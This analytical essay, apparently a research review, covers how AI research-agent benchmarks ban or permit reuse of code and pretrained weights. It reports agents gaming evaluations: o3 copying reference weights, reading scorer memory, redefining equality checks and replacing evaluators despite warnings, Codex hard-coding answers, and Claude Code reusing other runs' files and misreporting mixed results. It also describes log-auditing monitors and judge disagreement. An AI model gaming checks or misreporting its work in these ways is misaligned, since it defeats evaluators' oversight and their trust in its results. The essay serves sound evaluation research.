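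All agents get the same files, so this exception doesn't make the comparison between them unfair. The results also show that good weights don't guarantee a good model. The starting script already uses DINOv3 and scores 0.660 on a measure of how well predicted regions overlap with the correct ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.832, but Kimi K2.5 and Qwen 3.6+ averaged 0.604 and 0.626, which is worse than the starting script.

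### An audit with no reported cases

Kampa and colleagues put the rules in the prompt. Afterwards they check the agent's printed output, the files on disk and the record of its tool calls, and disqualify runs that broke the rules. Snapshots of the files are useful because an agent that downloaded weights would have to store them somewhere.

They ran seven agents five times on each task, a total of 245 runs. Their introduction mentions protocol violations as one of the ways in which agents failed, but they don't describe a single case or say how many there were. The table of success rates suggests that there were few or none. It shows six runs without a valid score, and the paper gives an innocent explanation for each:

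- In three runs, Claude models saved their work in a format that the evaluation script couldn't load.
- In two runs, Qwen 3.6+ had programming errors that it didn't fix in time.
- In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 refused to edit the files it had been given.

No run is therefore missing, as one might be after a disqualification, so probably no agent was caught using forbidden weights. This doesn't show whether any agent tried. The contrast with PostTrainBench is plausible because agents there can use the whole web and have ten hours in which to get stuck.

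Agents can still draw on what they learned in training when pretrained weights are banned. On the Shakespeare task, the Claude models and GPT-5.5 kept to the standard design of nanoGPT, a public repository for training small language models, and tuned it carefully. Kampa and colleagues suspect that agents rely more on memorized patterns than on reasoning from first principles. "From scratch" here describes the submitted model's weights, not necessarily the origin of its design.

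### RE-Bench: speeding up training by skipping it

RE-Bench is a set of seven AI research tasks from METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do on their own. Kampa and colleagues classify it as a benchmark that doesn't require training from scratch.

In one task, the agent gets a script that fine-tunes a language model and has to make the script run faster without changing the result. The scoring program times the script and compares the weights it produces with those of a reference model. In METR's public version, a solution is valid if the absolute differences between corresponding weights sum to less than 5.3. A shorter running time gives a better score.

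The reference weights for this task already exist as a file, so a script that copied them into the output folder would finish almost at once and match them perfectly. CAISI would call this "solution contamination", since the reference weights are there to check the work.

Copying the weights would also be useless to a user. People speed up a training script to run it again with other data or settings, and the copied weights would then be wrong. The email company could reasonably use the downloaded model, but here the user needs the faster script, and the weights only serve to test it. An evaluator could detect copying by running the agent's script on new training data and comparing the result with a reference model trained on the same data.

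### What o3 did

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, from June 2025, reports that OpenAI's o3 eventually gamed the scoring in every run of one RE-Bench task. This was probably the fine-tuning task, because a later replication cites METR's reward-hacking rate on that task as almost 100%.

Such behaviour was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench as on HCAST, METR's collection of software tasks, where METR found it in 0.7% of runs. That implies a rate of about 30% on RE-Bench. METR offers three possible explanations:

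1. On RE-Bench, o3 could see the entire scoring function. This made the function easier to get around, and may also have given the model the idea.
2. RE-Bench tasks may be more difficult.
3. METR used different scaffolds for the two sets of tasks.

The way METR searched may also have contributed to the difference. On RE-Bench, people looked at runs with suspiciously high scores, then read every run in the three groups of tasks where they had found cheating. Reading every run turned up far more cases than checking high scores alone, because many attempts to cheat had failed. On HCAST, people reviewed only the runs that a language model flagged as suspicious. METR tried both filters on runs by an older Claude model, and each missed cases that the other found. The true rate on HCAST may therefore be higher than 0.7%, which would reduce the ratio, though hardly enough to remove the difference.

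METR's count doesn't separate agents that handed in existing weights from agents that tampered with the scoring. The examples it describes in detail are mostly tampering:

| Task | What o3 did | Existing answer or tampering |
|---|---|---|
| write a fast program for a GPU | searched the scoring program's memory for the correct answer and returned it, and disabled a step needed for accurate timing | both |
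| pass a check that two results are equal | changed the meaning of "equal" so that the check always succeeded | tampering |
| solve programming-contest problems | replaced the evaluator with one that always gives full marks | tampering |

None of these exploits involves weights, so a ban on pretrained models would not have prevented them. Cutting off the internet would not have prevented them either, since everything o3 exploited was already on the machine.

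Another RE-Bench task, Restricted MLM, has something closer to a rule about reuse, since the agent may use only a small subset of PyTorch's operations. Models often used forbidden operations, and the scoring program didn't always detect this, so they could get very high scores. METR couldn't tell whether the models were breaking the rule to score higher or had forgotten it, so it left the task out of its count. PostTrainBench's judge avoids this problem because it checks only whether the agent used a forbidden model or test data, whatever the reason.

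### Telling the agent not to copy

METR also tested whether adding instructions to the prompt would reduce cheating on the fine-tuning task. It tried four additions, with 20 runs each, and recorded whether o3's first response contained a plan to game the scoring. Telling o3 to solve the task as intended, or not to cheat, made almost no difference. When the prompt presented the work as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 still planned to cheat in 14 of the 20 runs. Misunderstanding alone doesn't explain this, because when METR asked o3 ten times whether one of its plans on another task, the GPU program, followed the user's intention, it answered no every time.

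For *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, a participant in a short AI safety course ran o3 on the fine-tuning task ten times per prompt, with a language model as judge:

| Prompt | Runs judged to be cheating |
|---|---|
| original instructions | 10 of 10 |
| with a sentence saying that the agent can't just copy the reference model | no improvement |
| with a warning that cheating will lead to disqualification | 3 of 10 |
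| rewritten as a casual request from a colleague, without the warning | no improvement |

In the seven runs that passed with the warning, o3 tried plausible ways to speed up the training. The difference between ten and three is too large to be chance, but the judge had been given only a few informal checks. The judge also looked for any way of avoiding the work, so the results don't show how many runs copied the reference weights and how many skipped the training by other means.

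## ResearchGym and ProgramBench: blocked websites, log audits and disputed cases

A warning about disqualification reduced o3's cheating but didn't end it. Evaluators who want to enforce a ban therefore have to block the forbidden material, check the logs afterwards, or do both. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) does both.

### Everything except the authors' method

ResearchGym asks an agent to invent a method instead of replicating one. Garikaparthi and colleagues took five papers given special recognition at 2025 conferences and turned each paper's repository into a starting point. They kept the datasets, the evaluation scripts and the code for the older methods used as baselines, but removed the paper's new method. The agent gets a description of the research goal and a table of the baselines' scores with an empty row called "Your Method", but not the paper. In the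 main runs, it had 12 hours on one GPU and $10 of model use to fill that row with better scores.

The agent can therefore reuse much of the authors' repository, and only their contribution is off limits. AutoExperiment also deletes code from a working repository, but its agents can read in the paper what the missing code should do.

Removing a method cleanly was difficult because its traces were scattered through helper functions, settings files and option names. One task involves continual learning, in which a model must learn new classes of images without forgetting the old ones. The method to be removed was a variant of LoRA, a technique that fine-tunes a large model by training a small set of added weights. Some of the older methods also use LoRA, so Garikaparthi and colleagues left the general LoRA code in place, although they worried that it would steer agents towards similar ideas.

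They later looked at more than 20 runs on this task, and every one combined LoRA with a penalty for changing important weights. They suspect the visible code often has this effect. But the task description also suggests using LoRA-based techniques, which could explain the pattern just as well.

To check that it hadn't removed too much code, ResearchGym put each withheld method back and got close to the original paper's published scores. An agent that finds the withheld code therefore has a nearly complete solution.

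### Blocking 160 addresses

Garikaparthi and colleagues wanted agents to have the resources of a human researcher. They supplied keys for Hugging Face, Kaggle and a database of scientific papers, along with a web search tool. They then blocked 160 web addresses connected with the five papers:

| Kind of page | Addresses blocked |
|---|---|
| arXiv, where researchers post papers before publication | 57 |
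| mirrors and archives | 31 |
| official conference proceedings | 21 |
| authors' and project pages | 19 |
| GitHub | 16 |
| academic search sites | 16 |

PaperBench's blacklists cover only code, because its agents are supposed to read the paper. In ResearchGym, the paper itself contains the answer, and hiding a single paper meant blocking about 30 addresses. ResearchGym's block is meant to keep the agent from seeing this material, whereas PaperBench's text search finds violations only afterwards. Both methods work only if someone has listed the right addresses. Garikaparthi and colleagues describe their block as part of the web search and don't say whether it also covers command-line downloads.

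The search tool also hides pages published after a cutoff date, which the paper gives as October 2024 in one place and the end of December 2024 in another. First drafts of two of the five papers went online in October 2024, so under the later cutoff, only the list of blocked addresses would stop an agent from finding them.

Neither measure affects what a model learned in training. Garikaparthi and colleagues chose papers that came out after 30 September 2024, when GPT-5's training data ends, but they also tested newer models, whose training data may end later.

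One ResearchGym experiment suggests how much an agent would gain by getting past the block. It gave an agent the core idea of each withheld method, but no code or settings. With one such run per task, the agent averaged 53% of the original papers' scores, compared with 39% for ordinary runs. On continual learning, the run with the hint reached 78.5% accuracy, slightly below the best run without it (80.4%) and well below the best older method (86.8%), whose code the agent already had. The runs are few and their results very uneven, but they suggest that reading the blocked paper would have helped these agents much less than finding its code.

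Only one of the 15 ordinary runs, all with GPT-5, beat the older methods, and it did so on only one of its task's two main measures. The task was about explaining the predictions a model makes from time series. The run scored 0.589 on that measure, against 0.463 for the original paper's method, but on the other measure it scored lower than the best older method. The agent's method differed from the paper's, which had been withheld, so the agent probably had not found the paper.

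### An agent that reads the logs

After a run, a second agent based on GPT-5 inspects the logs, the saved versions of the code and the changed files. It first works out how the task's scores should be computed, then traces each score claimed by the first agent to an actual computation. It also checks the grading scripts for changes and reads the transcript for signs that a violation was deliberate.

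The inspector's instructions sort violations by severity:

- Critical violations include changing the grading scripts and reporting results that no program produced.
- Major violations include using files from other runs and combining results from incompatible settings.
- Moderate problems include incomplete evaluations and unclear methods.

The first group always leads to the verdict "suspicious" and the second usually does. For the third, the inspector asks a person to review the run. Looking up the authors' paper or code isn't on the list. The ban on the withheld method therefore depends almost entirely on the website block, and the log audit mostly enforces other rules.

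Garikaparthi and colleagues tuned the inspector's instructions on six records of real runs that they had altered. Of the five records they describe, the inspector called the three with cheating suspicious, with a stated confidence of 0.95 to 0.99, and passed the two harmless ones. It also called the sixth suspicious, but they don't say whether that record contained cheating. Because they used these records to improve the instructions, the good result is weak evidence of how well the inspector works on new runs.

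Its verdicts on real runs were less decisive:

| Agent | Runs | Pass | Suspicious | Needs review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchGym's own agent | 25 | 10 | 11 | 2 |
| Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent | 7 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Codex | 10 | 2 | 0 | 8 |

Two runs in the first row have no verdict. Some of the runs are incomplete, so 11 out of 25 isn't the rate of cheating among the runs used for the published scores.

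When people checked the verdicts, they found real cheating in every run that the inspector had called suspicious. By contrast, all the flags from MLE-bench's checker were false alarms. Garikaparthi and colleagues also report a high rate of false negatives for the inspector, but they use the term both for harmless runs that it sent for review, which most people would call false alarms, and for cheating that it may have missed.

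The table suggests that the inspector missed cheating or at least underrated it. The two violations described in detail came from Claude Code and belong to the major group, yet no Claude Code run received the verdict "suspicious". If those two runs were among the seven, the inspector at most recommended human review for them. It recommended human review in 16 of its 40 verdicts, which left a good deal of the work to people. The inspector costs about 60 cents per run, so it is at least a cheap way to decide which logs to read first.

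### Copying from an earlier run

The first of the two cases happened on the time-series task. Claude Code couldn't generate artificial data it needed, so it searched the machine and found folders from five earlier runs. It copied about six megabytes of finished calculations into its own folder, saying openly that it would try the data "from the previous run".

Garikaparthi and colleagues call this unambiguous cheating, because the other agents had to do the calculations themselves. The reuse did make the comparison unfair, but the published instructions only forbid dummy data and hard-coded components, and don't mention files from earlier runs. In a research group, recalculating data that was already on the shared disk would waste time, and the agent had no obvious way to know that these folders belonged to competitors. Garikaparthi and colleagues solved the problem by separating the runs,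 and say that the final runs weren't affected.

The second case involved misreported results, not reuse. On a task about matching pictures with text, Claude Code reported 79.0% for finding text from a picture and 79.26% for finding a picture from text, as if one method had achieved both. The figures came from two different settings, each of which scored 0.1% in the other direction. Garikaparthi and colleagues threw out these results. This case is easier to judge than the copied files because the problem is clear without knowing the agent's intentions or the wording of the rules.

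### Reading other runs when no rule forbids it

Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) came across the same problem while comparing Claude Code and Codex in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*. The agents had to write a program that recognises which verses of the Quran appear in an automatic transcript of a recitation and splits the transcript by verse. Each agent worked alone for up to an hour. It changed the program, measured the error and kept the change if the error fell.

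In the first study, Codex reduced the error to about a tenth of Claude's, largely by writing the answers for particular recordings into its program. The instructions didn't forbid this. Askarbekuly and colleagues therefore planned a second study to score the programs on recordings the agents had never seen.

Early in that study, a Codex run read the logs of the first study and the unfinished solution of a Claude run, because the runs shared a git database that stored versions of their code. Claude twice used its long-term memory feature to save advice for "future runs on this repo". No later run received the advice, but only because Askarbekuly and colleagues never used the same folder twice.

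No rule forbade either action, and both would be good practice in an ordinary project, where people are supposed to read earlier results and leave notes for whoever comes next. But they spoil an experiment that treats each run as an independent attempt, because a Codex run that borrows from Claude no longer shows what Codex can do by itself.

Askarbekuly and colleagues discarded and repeated the Codex run and a Claude run that they had started in a folder where the test data was visible. Each new run got a fresh copy of the project without shared history, logs or test data. They published the logs of the discarded runs so readers can check what they left out.

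Repeating the run seems fairer than PaperBench's score of zero when the agent has broken no rule, because a zero would penalize the agent for a mistake in the set-up. It is harder to defend if the agent has broken a clear rule, because the published average would not show the cheating.

The runs of the first study also shared a git database, and Askarbekuly and colleagues can't rule out that some agents read work from other runs. They argue that this wouldn't explain the answers written into Codex's programs, since copying a solution without such answers wouldn't have introduced them. That argument holds if Codex copied from Claude, whose programs contained none, but not if a later Codex run copied from an earlier one. All three Codex runs produced programs with answers written into them, but the runs may not be independent cases.

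### Rebuilding programs with the internet on

In the cases so far, people could agree on what the agent had done and whether it mattered. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a panel of judges fails to agree. It tests software engineering, not machine-learning research, but its central ban resembles PaperBench's.

ProgramBench gives an agent a finished program and its manual, but not its source code. The agent has to write a program that behaves the same way, in any programming language. Hidden tests then compare the two programs. The 200 tasks range from small command-line tools to FFmpeg, a widely used program for converting audio and video. None of the nine models originally evaluated passed every test on any task.

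The source code of all 200 programs is public. In early trials, Claude Opus 4.5 identified a program's project from its help text and cloned the repository, which left it little to do except compile the code.

Yang and colleagues first tried leaving the internet on, forbidding such shortcuts in the instructions and searching the logs for violations. They used three copies each of GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as judges. Each judge read the commands of each run and checked whether the agent had looked up the original source code or handed in the original program inside a thin wrapper. If at least five of the nine judges found a violation, the run counted as cheating.

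A majority of ProgramBench's judges flagged GPT-5 mini on only 1% of tasks, but Gemini 3 Flash on 20%, Claude Opus 4.6 on 21% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 36%. For the last three models, looking up source code made up 79% to 95% of the violations. Their rates are far above the 1.5% of runs that PaperBench's developers disqualified, but PaperBench tested older models. Its monitor also looked only for listed addresses, whereas ProgramBench's judges could flag any source code they considered off limits.

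### How much the judges disagreed

The judges disagreed on 16% of tasks for GPT-5 mini and on 40% to 57% for the other three models. Yang and colleagues seem to count every task on which the nine judges weren't unanimous, so a few mistakes can produce a high figure. If each judge independently got one task in 20 wrong, the panel would split on 37% of tasks, mostly eight to one.

A better measure is Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

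κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is how often two judges agree on average. Pₑ is how often they would agree if they voted at random but flagged the same overall share of runs. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Kappa was 0.57 over all 786 runs the judges assessed, which Yang and colleagues describe as moderate.

Kappa was highest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, at 0.60, and lowest for GPT-5 mini, at 0.16. Almost all of GPT-5 mini's runs were clean, so two judges would nearly always agree by chance, and the low kappa doesn't mean that its runs were the hardest to judge. If each judge flagged 2% of runs, for example, they would agree by chance 96.1% of the time, and an actual agreement of 96.7% would give a kappa of only 0.16.

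For Claude Sonnet 4.6, many tasks got either no flags or all nine, so most of its 36% probably reflects clear violations. The judges were closely divided on more of Claude Opus 4.6's tasks, so its 21% could change a lot if the threshold were four or six votes.

### The handlr case

One task was to rebuild handlr, a program written in Rust. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also chose Rust for its version. While working, it opened the folder where Rust's package manager keeps the source code of downloaded libraries and read several of them, including clap, which many Rust programs use to process command-line options, and xdg-mime, which deals with file types.

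Five of the nine judges classified this as looking up source code, so the run counted as cheating by majority vote. The other four considered it legitimate because the agent had read other people's libraries, not handlr itself.

The published rules seem to favour the minority. They forbid agents to download the project they are rebuilding as a package and then read the stored source code. Nothing in them forbids reading a different library. However, they name this very folder as an example of where an agent must not look. A judge who went by the location would flag the run, and a judge who went by what the agent read there would not. (These rules come from the final version of the benchmark, so the judges may have worked with a different wording.)

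The majority's view also has some merit. Although clap would tell an agent almost nothing about handlr in particular, a library for file types might contain much of what a program like handlr does, and reading it could replace some of the experimenting with the finished program that the benchmark is supposed to test. It also matters how the agent chose these libraries. Picking them itself would be normal practice for a Rust programmer, but if it took them from handlr's own list of dependencies, it had already looked at the forbidden project. Yang and colleagues don't say which happened.

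On another task, codesnap, Sonnet 4.6 fetched web pages documenting the project it was supposed to rebuild. Four judges flagged this and five didn't, so the run counted as clean. It is odd that this run passed while the one in which the agent read other people's libraries failed. One changed vote in each case would have reversed both results.

PaperBench's text search would not have flagged handlr. The search is more predictable than a panel of judges, but it does not settle which kinds of help are too much.

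### Cutting off the internet

Yang and colleagues tried to describe the forbidden behaviour more precisely, but more capable models kept finding workarounds that the instructions hadn't mentioned. Models also sometimes seemed unsure what was allowed. While rebuilding FFmpeg, for example, Sonnet 4.6 hesitated over whether it could download a library that was in the same repository as FFmpeg's source code. Yang and colleagues eventually turned off internet access for all runs.

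This wasn't enough on its own, because copies of the source code could remain on the machine after the original program was built. ProgramBench now builds the program in one container and moves only the finished program to another. It still tells agents what is forbidden, so that they don't waste time trying it.

An offline agent can still use source code it memorized in training. Yang and colleagues tested for this by making agents use a different programming language from the original, which should make memorized code less useful. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did noticeably worse, but all three GPT models improved by 4.2%. The Claude models may have relied on memorized code, or they may have been better at choosing a suitable language.

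The offline rule removes most disputes about what an agent looked up, but it makes the work less realistic. The original programs use a median of 10 outside libraries, and one uses 113. An offline agent can't install them, so it has to write those parts itself or do without, and it may have to build more than the original programmers did. It also can't look up how a programming tool works. Yang and colleagues also had to leave out programs that need the internet, such as a Wikipedia reader and a chess program that connects to an online chess site.

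An evaluator could restore some of this by giving the machine a collection of approved libraries that excludes the project the agent has to rebuild. The rules could then allow the agent to read anything in the collection, which would have settled the handlr case in advance. Someone would have to check the collection for copies of the project, but only once per task rather than after every run.

For machine-learning research, the collection would also have to include datasets, pretrained models and scientific papers, and whoever assembled it would make some of the researcher's choices for the agent. An agent loses less by this if it would not have searched on its own. Garikaparthi and colleagues encouraged their agents to survey the literature before settling on an idea, but the agents rarely did.

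## Why research automation should reuse code, and what a ban still measures

A research team that uses an agent for its own work wants a result it can trust. It doesn't need an approved collection of code or a log audit, and if someone has already published half of the program, the agent should normally start from that half.

### What a team gains from reuse

The most obvious gain is time, although it is hard to quantify. In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, Edward Raff (2019) tried to implement 255 papers without looking at the original code. One successful attempt took him four and a half years, with interruptions. That is an extreme case, and he didn't time the same work with access to the code. For agents, the closest evidence is AutoExperiment, where success fell as Kim and colleagues removed more of the repository, but that result measures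 success rather than time.

Reuse also makes comparisons with older methods more convincing. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, describe an agent that had to design an alarm that goes off when a model for tabular data becomes less accurate on new data. The agent compared its alarm with D3M, an existing method with public code, but made the comparison less convincing by writing its own version of D3M instead of running the original.

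Viet Nguyen, who had led a human study of the same question, asked in his review why the agent had reimplemented existing methods. He wanted at least a check of the agent's version against the original. The agent had raised a similar objection in its final review of its own paper, where it wrote that beating its own reimplementations was weaker evidence than beating released code. Nguyen considered the win over D3M and one other method the paper's only respectable result, and that result depended on code that nobody had compared with the original.

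New code also brings new errors. *A Siren Song of Open Source Reproducibility* (Raff and Farris, 2022) cites studies from the 1990s in which Hatton found more than one defect per 150 lines of scientific software. At that rate, a 1,500-line reimplementation would contain more than ten defects. Public code has defects too, but its earlier users may have found some of them.

Hatton also ran independent implementations of one algorithm on identical inputs, and their outputs agreed to only one significant figure. Accuracies of 76% and 84% are the same to one significant figure, and many papers claim improvements much smaller than that 8-point gap. A team that rewrites an old method could therefore miss the published result by more than the improvement it hopes to show, even if nobody made a gross mistake. Running the original code reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Raff and Farris also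 cite a 2020 study in which randomness inside common libraries changed results by as much as 10% on the same hardware.

Pretrained models mainly save computing power. An agent that writes code ten times faster still has to wait for a large model to train. For this reason, Kampa and colleagues made their one exception to the ban on pretrained weights. The saving in computing power will probably outlast the saving in programmers' time, which shrinks as agents write code faster.

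### What independent code can reveal

Raff and Farris accept that shared code helps people adopt a method quickly. Their objection is that it can also hide faults in the paper. (They call running the authors' code "replication" and writing new code "reproducibility", the reverse of PaperBench's usage.)

Raff and Farris's main example is word2vec, an influential 2013 method for turning words into lists of numbers. Many researchers studied it, but they used the original program or direct translations of it. A blog post first pointed out in 2019 that the program performs different steps from those the paper describes. As far as Raff and Farris know, nobody has obtained the results from the paper's description alone.

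They argue that research would have been better off if the code had stayed private, because other people's failed attempts to reproduce the work would have forced the original researchers to correct their description. This is speculation, and they admit they don't know how to test it. The example supports a narrower conclusion, that running a program does not check whether the paper describes it correctly. It hardly supports withholding code, because nobody could have compared the paper with a private program.

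An agent that needs word2vec as a baseline should still run the original program, since that program produced the published results. But the agent could then wrongly explain those results by citing steps that the program doesn't perform. To guard against this, a team could have an agent write a small version from the paper and compare its output with the repository's. If the outputs differed, the paper, the repository or the new version would have a fault, and the team could look for it before building on any of them.

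Repositories also pass on choices that nobody has examined. Adam, a widely used procedure for adjusting a network's weights during training, came with default settings whose origin neither the paper nor the code explains. Later researchers got much better results in some cases by correcting details of the method. Adam is simple enough that many people have written their own versions, but this offers little protection because anyone who took the default settings from the paper still inherited them.

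Raff and Farris also worry about authors' incentives. If the code is available, an author can leave awkward details out of the paper, and a reviewer can run the program, see that it works and never check whether it does what the paper describes. The same could happen in an automated project. An agent that copies a working module may base its report on the module's documentation, and a supervisor who sees good results has little reason to read the code.

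Public code isn't automatically free to use. Permissive licences usually require anyone who passes the code on to keep the copyright notice, while some other licences require them to publish their own program under the same licence. If code has no licence, the author generally keeps the rights to it. Model weights often have separate terms. An agent that pastes a function into a new file can easily drop the copyright notice, and if it keeps no record of the source, the team may not be able to restore the notice.

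Credit for ideas matters too, and a licence doesn't settle it. In his review, Nguyen complained that the agent's recommended alarm was either identical to one published method or a part of another. The agent's paper named the second method, yet listed the alarm among its own contributions. Nguyen wanted the alarm described as a baseline.

### Why Raff avoided the authors' code

Raff, who later also led the 2024 review of research on rigour, studied what makes it possible to implement a paper from its text. He dropped a paper from the study if he saw the authors' code before he had succeeded, because he was then no longer independent and might have filled a gap in the description, or corrected a mismatch, without noticing. He allowed himself standard libraries such as PyTorch.

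The 255 papers appeared between 1984 and 2017. Raff generally counted a paper as a success if his own code confirmed at least 75% of its claims, with some allowance for claims about speed and rankings. He succeeded with 162 (63.5%). He recorded 26 features of each paper and tested which were related to success.

Raff found no statistically significant evidence that papers with public code were easier or harder to implement from their text (p = 0.213). He never used the released code, so this result doesn't show whether code is useful to someone who wants a paper's results. The selection of papers also complicates the comparison. If he got stuck on a paper and looked at its code, he excluded it from the sample, whereas a paper without public code stayed in as a failure.

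Clear writing mattered much more. Raff succeeded with every paper he could almost completely implement after one reading. He succeeded more often with papers that specified their settings, and less often with those that had many equations per page. He remembered his failures as coming from ambiguous notation, missing steps or settings, and formulas he had to derive himself.

Raff also asked authors for help with 50 papers. He succeeded with 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied, but only 1 of the other 24. He warns that a reply may have motivated him to keep trying, and authors who answer questions may also write better papers. Still, the difference is so large that the answers probably helped. PaperBench's clarifications give its agents some of the help that Raff had to ask for.

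One person made all 255 attempts. Many of the papers interested him because he was writing a machine-learning library, and some described famous algorithms that lecture notes also explain. Someone with a different background might have had a different success rate. For example, he never succeeded with a paper that needed a cluster of computers or with one on Bayesian methods.

Raff's rule closely resembles PaperBench's, but Raff compared papers by trying to reproduce each one himself, so a failure counted against the paper. Starace and colleagues compare agents on a fixed set of papers and count a failure against the agent. Raff, an experienced researcher, failed to reproduce more than a third of the papers he tried, which suggests that in a benchmark without clarifications, agents would sometimes be marked down for gaps in the papers.

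### Two projects in which agents could reuse anything

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on research questions whose answers were not yet public. They took the central question from each of two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 of model use, credits for renting GPUs and full web access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agent's papers as if for the conference.

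The agents did essentially all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired broken GPU environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in to patch a fault in the scaffold, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft. The reviewers still rejected both papers, giving 1 out of 6 to the one on alarms and 2 to the one on controlling a language model's personality by changing its weights.

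Most of the criticism was about the agents' judgment. The agent working on alarms tried a few ways of using the model's internal signals, and when they failed, it concluded that no such signal could help. The agent working on personality had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Each run ended with more than half of the model budget unspent. Saving more hours by copying code would have done little for these papers, since the agents already left time and money unused.

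Kirgis and colleagues did not run a version of the experiment with reuse forbidden, so the results can't show how much reuse helps. But several complaints in the reviews are about too little reuse. Besides asking about D3M, Nguyen wanted more tests on real datasets whose contents change over time or between groups, instead of artificial changes. David Africa, who reviewed the paper on personality, objected that the agent had apparently picked its five traits by hand when it could have taken them from established psychology or an earlier paper. In each case, without being told to, the agent made something it could have looked up. A benchmark that forbids reuse can't measure this weakness and may reward it.

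The evidence is limited to two questions. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own answers in mind. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. That agent did find a real dataset with the right kind of change, but it also ran experiments that were too small and contributed nothing new.

### Work that starts from somebody's files

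*ARE-bench* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tests a more ordinary use of agents. Its 75 tasks are requests taken from the middle of recorded sessions in which researchers worked with an agent on their own projects. The tested agent gets the request, a summary of earlier decisions that still apply, and the project's files as they were when the request was made, including outdated drafts and failed attempts. A language model checks the work against about 16 yes-or-no requirements per task, and the agent succeeds only if it meets them all.

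The best model, GPT-6.1-Sol, succeeded in 66.2% of attempts, and Claude Opus 5.5 in 56.9%. The other five models each succeeded in less than 40%. Most failures were near misses. GPT-6.1-Sol missed only one or two requirements in 47 of its 76 failed attempts.

Every task in ARE-bench begins with existing work, so an agent that ignored the files and started from scratch would usually fail. But the requirements describe the outcome and don't prescribe a method, and Lin and colleagues don't compare agents that reuse public code with agents that write their own. The overall scores therefore don't measure how much reusing public code helps.

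One task shows how the choice arises in practice. A researcher wanted to reproduce CylindFormer, a method for matching photographs to three-dimensional scans, but the official repository contained only a README file, so the researcher and the original agent wrote the program from the paper. PaperBench uses a rule to imitate this situation. When training ran much too slowly and one of the error measures stayed at zero, the researcher asked for a repair that kept to the published method.

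The method includes KPConv, a component that combines information from neighbouring points in the scan. The requirements accept either a correct open-source version or a new one. In one attempt, an agent using a DeepSeek model supplied a component named KPConv that processed each point without using its neighbours. A correct public implementation would have met the requirement. The program must also reuse the published weights of DINOv2, a pretrained vision model, because the original method loads them.

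A different attempt got training running again and met 16 of the 20 requirements. It failed the other four because it had changed how the method aligned image features, measured overlap and calculated errors. Someone who checked only that training was running would have accepted the repair.

Research agents may themselves descend from shared code. In *AI-Research Agents in the Wild*, Komissarov and Ustyuzhanin (2026) catalogued 139 public repositories and 101 papers on automated research. They grouped 52 of the repositories into families with similar designs. A family may be based on copied code, shared infrastructure, borrowed ideas or mere resemblance, so its size doesn't measure how much code its members share. They could match the code accompanying 15 of the papers to a repository in the catalogue.

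They also drew 212 links between papers and repositories, based on their own judgment that the two items were related. When they checked the full text of seven papers, they found a mention of the linked repository for only 3 of 29 links. These figures don't measure whether agents reuse code while they work, or whether reuse improves their results.

### A project with ten components

Suppose a team wants to test a new way of choosing training images for a classifier. The project has ten components, and public code exists for the first seven. The hours in this example are invented, and the hours for reuse include finding, installing and checking the code.

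| Component | Hours if written from scratch | Hours with reuse |
|---|---|---|
| data loading | 6 | 1 |
| image classifier | 12 | 1 |
| training program | 8 | 1 |
| first older method for comparison | 16 | 3 |
| second older method for comparison | 20 | 4 |
| accuracy measures | 6 | 1 |
| charts and statistical tests | 4 | 1 |
| the new selection method | 20 | 20 |
| experiment on why it works | 12 | 12 |
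| analysis of where it fails | 16 | 16 |
| **Total** | **120** | **60** |

Public code exists for 70% of the components, but reuse only halves the work because the three new ones take just as long. Reuse doesn't save time on every component. If the repository for the second older method were broken and took 25 hours to repair, rewriting that method would be quicker, but reuse would still save 39 hours overall. If an agent did everything in a tenth of the time, reuse would save six hours instead of 60. But the comparison with the older methods would be just as doubtful without their original code, and training any model from scratch would take just as much computing power.

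Now suppose that two agents take a benchmark in which they must write all ten components, each worth a tenth of the score:

| | Agent P | Agent Q |
|---|---|---|
| standard components that work | 7 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| new components that work | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| score from scratch | 80% | 70% |
| score if public code supplies the standard components | 80% | 100% |

P scores higher than Q on the benchmark, but only Q can finish the team's project. Seven tenths of the from-scratch score is for work that the team would never ask an agent to do.

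The example understates the benchmark's value in two ways. It assumes that Q can find good public code and fit it together, which the benchmark hasn't tested. It also treats skill at standard components as unrelated to skill at new ones, but an agent that can write a training program from memory is probably better at inventing a variation on it and at noticing a bug in someone else's. A from-scratch score should therefore partly predict how well an agent handles new components, though less well than the size of the score suggests.

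Evaluators could learn more from the same runs by reporting results for new and standard components separately. In PaperBench's rubric for the paper by Frans and colleagues, for example, they could separate the requirements on the new reward encoding from those on implicit Q-learning. Scores on the first group would be better evidence of what an agent can add when standard code is available.

A from-scratch score also directly predicts how well an agent will do some real tasks. The researcher who found an empty repository for CylindFormer needed an agent that could build a method from its description. Anyone who suspects that a published program doesn't match its paper needs one too. An agent would also have to work from scratch on a method so new that no code exists yet, although its inventor's agent would have no finished paper to follow.

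### From a benchmark score to research automation

Starace and colleagues proposed PaperBench as a possible measure of AI autonomy for the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These frameworks describe capabilities that would require a company to take further precautions. If automated AI research is one of them, an evaluator has to judge from test results how much research a model could do in practice.

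A ban on reuse can make that estimate too low. The agent that got 70% in the example could finish the project, and nothing outside the benchmark would stop it from using public code. For a safety threshold, an estimate that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high, because the company may decide that precautions aren't yet necessary. An evaluator who wants to know the most a model can achieve should let it use everything a real user could give it.

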